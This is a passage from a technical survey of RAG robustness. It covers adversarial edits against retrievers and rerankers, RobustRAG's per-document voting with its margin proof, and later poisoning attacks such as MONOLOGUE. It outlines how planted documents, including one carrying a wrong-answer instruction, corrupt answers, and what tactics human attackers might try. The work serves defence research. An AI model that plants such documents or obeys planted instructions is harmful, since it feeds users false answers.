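A model trained to distrust documents may rely on stored knowledge that is out of date. *Task Matters* (2025) tested models on tasks that require them to follow the supplied text even when it contradicts what they know. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower when the text contradicted its stored knowledge than when there was no conflict. Mixed training with random documents could make this problem worse because it rewards a model for relying on memory, but Yoran and colleagues did not test for that.

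### Retrievers and rerankers

Another way to protect the reader is to keep bad documents from reaching it. A retriever turns the question and each document into vectors and ranks the documents by similarity, which is fast enough for millions of documents. A reranker then reads the question together with each of the top documents and reorders them. Both produce a score, so an attacker's goal is to make an irrelevant document outscore the relevant ones.

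In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested five attacks. Three edit an irrelevant passage step by step until it ranks first, one with typos and simple word edits, one with word swaps guided by gradients, and one with replacements proposed by a masked language model. The fourth inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the passage's score rises. The fifth copies the question into an irrelevant passage.

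For typos, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, training adds a penalty whenever an altered passage p′ scores higher than the original p:

max(0, s(p′) − s(p))²,

where s is the model's score. Combined training applies all of these, adds inserted questions, and also shifts the word vectors along the gradient, as in the methods of Miyato and colleagues. The next table gives results for a reranker with 0.6 billion parameters. For the three editing attacks, it shows the average number of edits, where a failed attack counts as 512.

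| Reranker training | Typos and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence succeeds | Inserted question succeeds | Ordinary ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 3.08% | 61.5 |
| Typos and word edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.05% | 62.1 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 2.96% | 61.5 |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.20% | 0.03% | 61.9 |
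| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% | 0.03% | 62.4 |

Protection carried over from one kind of edit to another, but not between edits and insertions. Training on typos more than doubled the number of edits a typo attack needed and made the two swapping attacks harder, but it also made inserted sentences slightly more effective. Training on insertions nearly eliminated successful insertion attacks but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits. Training on typos and insertions together protected against both without hurting ordinary ranking.

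Language-model swaps are the best test of transfer, because none of the training methods used them. Combined training of the reranker raised the number of edits these swaps needed from 88 to 116, but lowered their success rate only from 93.8% to 92.4%. Tamber and colleagues allowed the attacker a very large number of attempts, up to 512 steps with 256 candidate edits at each, so these success rates exaggerate the practical danger. The retriever was weaker than the reranker. After combined training, the swaps still succeeded against it every time and needed only 44 edits on average.

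Even a perfect retriever would return some false documents. A page that gives the wrong date for a treaty is relevant to a question about that date, so the model that reads it still needs a defence against false information.

### A separate answer from each document

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a method that gives the language model one document at a time. The model answers from that document alone or says that it does not know, and a program combines the answers. A planted document can then corrupt only the answer drawn from it. Min and colleagues' sentence selector also judged pieces of text separately, but a distractor had to be selected only once to succeed.

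For multiple-choice questions, the program simply counts votes, and a short proof shows how much tampering the result can withstand. Suppose the leading answer has a votes and a rival has b, so the margin is m = a − b. At worst, changing one document turns a vote for the leader into a vote for the rival. Then a falls by one, b rises by one, and the margin falls by two. Changing k documents therefore reduces the margin by at most 2k, and the leader is certain to win if

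m > 2k.

Suppose ten documents produce 7, 2 and 1 votes for three answers, so the leading answer is 5 votes ahead of its closest rival. Changing one document can reduce that margin by up to 2. The leader therefore still wins by at least 5 votes to 4 if two documents are changed, but can lose by 5 votes to 4 if three are changed.

The proof holds whatever the attacker writes, including gibberish, a careful forgery or a hidden instruction to the model, and even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. None of the trained defences offers this guarantee, but it applies only to a limited number of documents and only when the original vote is clear enough.

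Xiang and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who adds documents instead of rewriting existing ones. If the system reads ten documents, adding two pushes out the two lowest-ranked. The leader is safe if its margin among the remaining eight is greater than two, since the new documents can add votes to a rival but cannot take any more from the leader. In the example above, if the two lowest-ranked documents had both voted for the leader, the other eight would vote 5, 2 and 1, and the margin of 3 would be enough.

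Adding a document is a weaker attack than rewriting one because the attacker cannot choose which documents to remove. With the language model Mistral 7B and ten documents, the vote was provably correct for 71% of multiple-choice questions when an attacker could add one document, and for 59% when the attacker could rewrite any one document.

Written answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" give the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each response and counts each keyword once per response, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word in a planted document. It drops rare keywords and asks the language model to answer from the rest, without the documents. To compute the guarantee, a program finds which keywords an attacker could add to or remove from the list, runs the model on every possible list, and takes the worst answer.

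| Model and type of question | All documents together, no attack | Separate answers, no attack | Separate answers, guaranteed against one added document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, multiple choice | 79.0 | 78.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, short answers | 61.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 80.4 | 76.4 | 69.6 |
| GPT-3.5, short answers | 65.4 | 56.4 | 37.8 |

These are accuracies on about 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news. Without an attack, Llama 2 lost almost no accuracy, but GPT-3.5 lost nine points on short answers. Reading the documents separately also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

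The last column gives the minimum accuracy, and accuracy under real attacks was higher. Xiang and colleagues planted a document containing an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. When Llama 2 read all the documents together, it answered 1% of the short-answer questions correctly. With separate answers and keywords, it answered 64% correctly.

### What a vote cannot guarantee

Voting fails when no single document contains the answer. To find out whom the painter of a picture married, a model may need one document that names the painter and another that names the painter's spouse. If it reads either one alone, it should answer "I don't know." Reading documents in small groups helps only if the necessary documents are in the same group, and one planted document can corrupt that group's answer.

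Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one document can answer. For questions that need more than one, they suggest splitting the question and voting on each part, much as Yoran and colleagues' models retrieve a document for each step. The guarantee would then have to hold at every step. If it held for 70% of questions at each of two independent steps, it would hold at both for only 49%. Irrelevant documents can also disrupt the splitting. Yoran and colleagues examined errors that low-ranked documents caused in Llama 2 on StrategyQA, and found that 77% were in the intermediate questions rather than the answers.

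Errors can also be correlated. If seven web pages copy one press release, an attacker who alters the release may change all seven votes. The proof remains correct, but k is now 7, so a margin of 5 gives no protection. The same language model also reads every document, so a phrase it regularly misunderstands can produce the same wrong vote many times without any attack.

Finally, the majority answer may be wrong from the start. If seven of ten documents name a former prime minister as the current one, the margin protects that outdated answer as well as it would a correct one. Xiang and colleagues avoid this problem in their reported figures by comparing each guaranteed answer with a reference answer. A deployed system can compute its margin but has no reference answer for checking whether the leading answer is true.

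Many questions also have few useful documents. If the model finds an answer in only one document out of ten and abstains on the other nine, a single planted document is enough to tie the vote. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) argues that attacks on a majority of the retrieved passages are impractical because planting and maintaining so many takes a lot of resources. This argument is weaker when the model abstains on most documents, because the attacker then needs only a majority of the votes cast.

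### Attacks designed after the defences

*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (October 2026) is the most direct later test of separate answering. It introduces MONOLOGUE, an attack that uses a program to optimize a single false document, and tests documents from this and four other attacks on a system modelled on RobustRAG. Separate answering reduced MONOLOGUE's success on all three datasets, but the attack still succeeded in 43% of cases on Natural Questions, 39% on HotpotQA and 20% on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries.

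These rates are well above the 15% maximum that Xiang and colleagues reported for earlier attacks. They are consistent with the proof, which does not cover questions with a narrow margin. HotpotQA's questions also need several documents, a known weak point. The attack's documents were not optimized against this defence, so an attacker who took it into account might do better. The experiment does not measure accuracy without an attack.

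*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports even higher attack success against RobustRAG, between 73% and 80%. The paper proposes a competing defence, and some of its experiments use ten malicious passages for every ordinary one. No vote can succeed under those conditions, so the figures are hard to compare with those from tests that use one planted document.

Some newer defences are tested against attacks designed to defeat them. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for contradictions between documents and keeps a consistent set. Its designers wrote an attack to get past this check. In one setting, the malicious document reached the final set for 12.6% of questions, compared with 12.3% for an ordinary attack, but did less harm once there. Testing a defence this way is better than replaying old attacks, but designers may miss weaknesses in their own defence that an outsider would find.

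A lower attack success rate can also hide new mistakes. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without an attack, and with and without a defence. They found that defences prevented some attacks but also led models to give the attacker's answer when they otherwise would not have. The defences ranked differently depending on the criterion. Refusing every question would bring attack success to zero, so *PRA-RAG* (2026), another defence with a provable bound, also requires a minimum accuracy.

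As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have had people write documents to defeat either mixed-document training or separate answering. The studies of mixed training described here used irrelevant documents or documents altered by a program. Even *ReliableRAG* (August 2026) used a language model to write its false documents, three for each question, all supporting the same wrong answer.

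Human attackers could try tactics that these programs did not, such as looking for questions that only one or two documents answer, or publishing the same claim on pages that seem unrelated. The proof gives the number of documents they would need against separate answering for a given question, but it does not cover how easily they could get that many into the search results.
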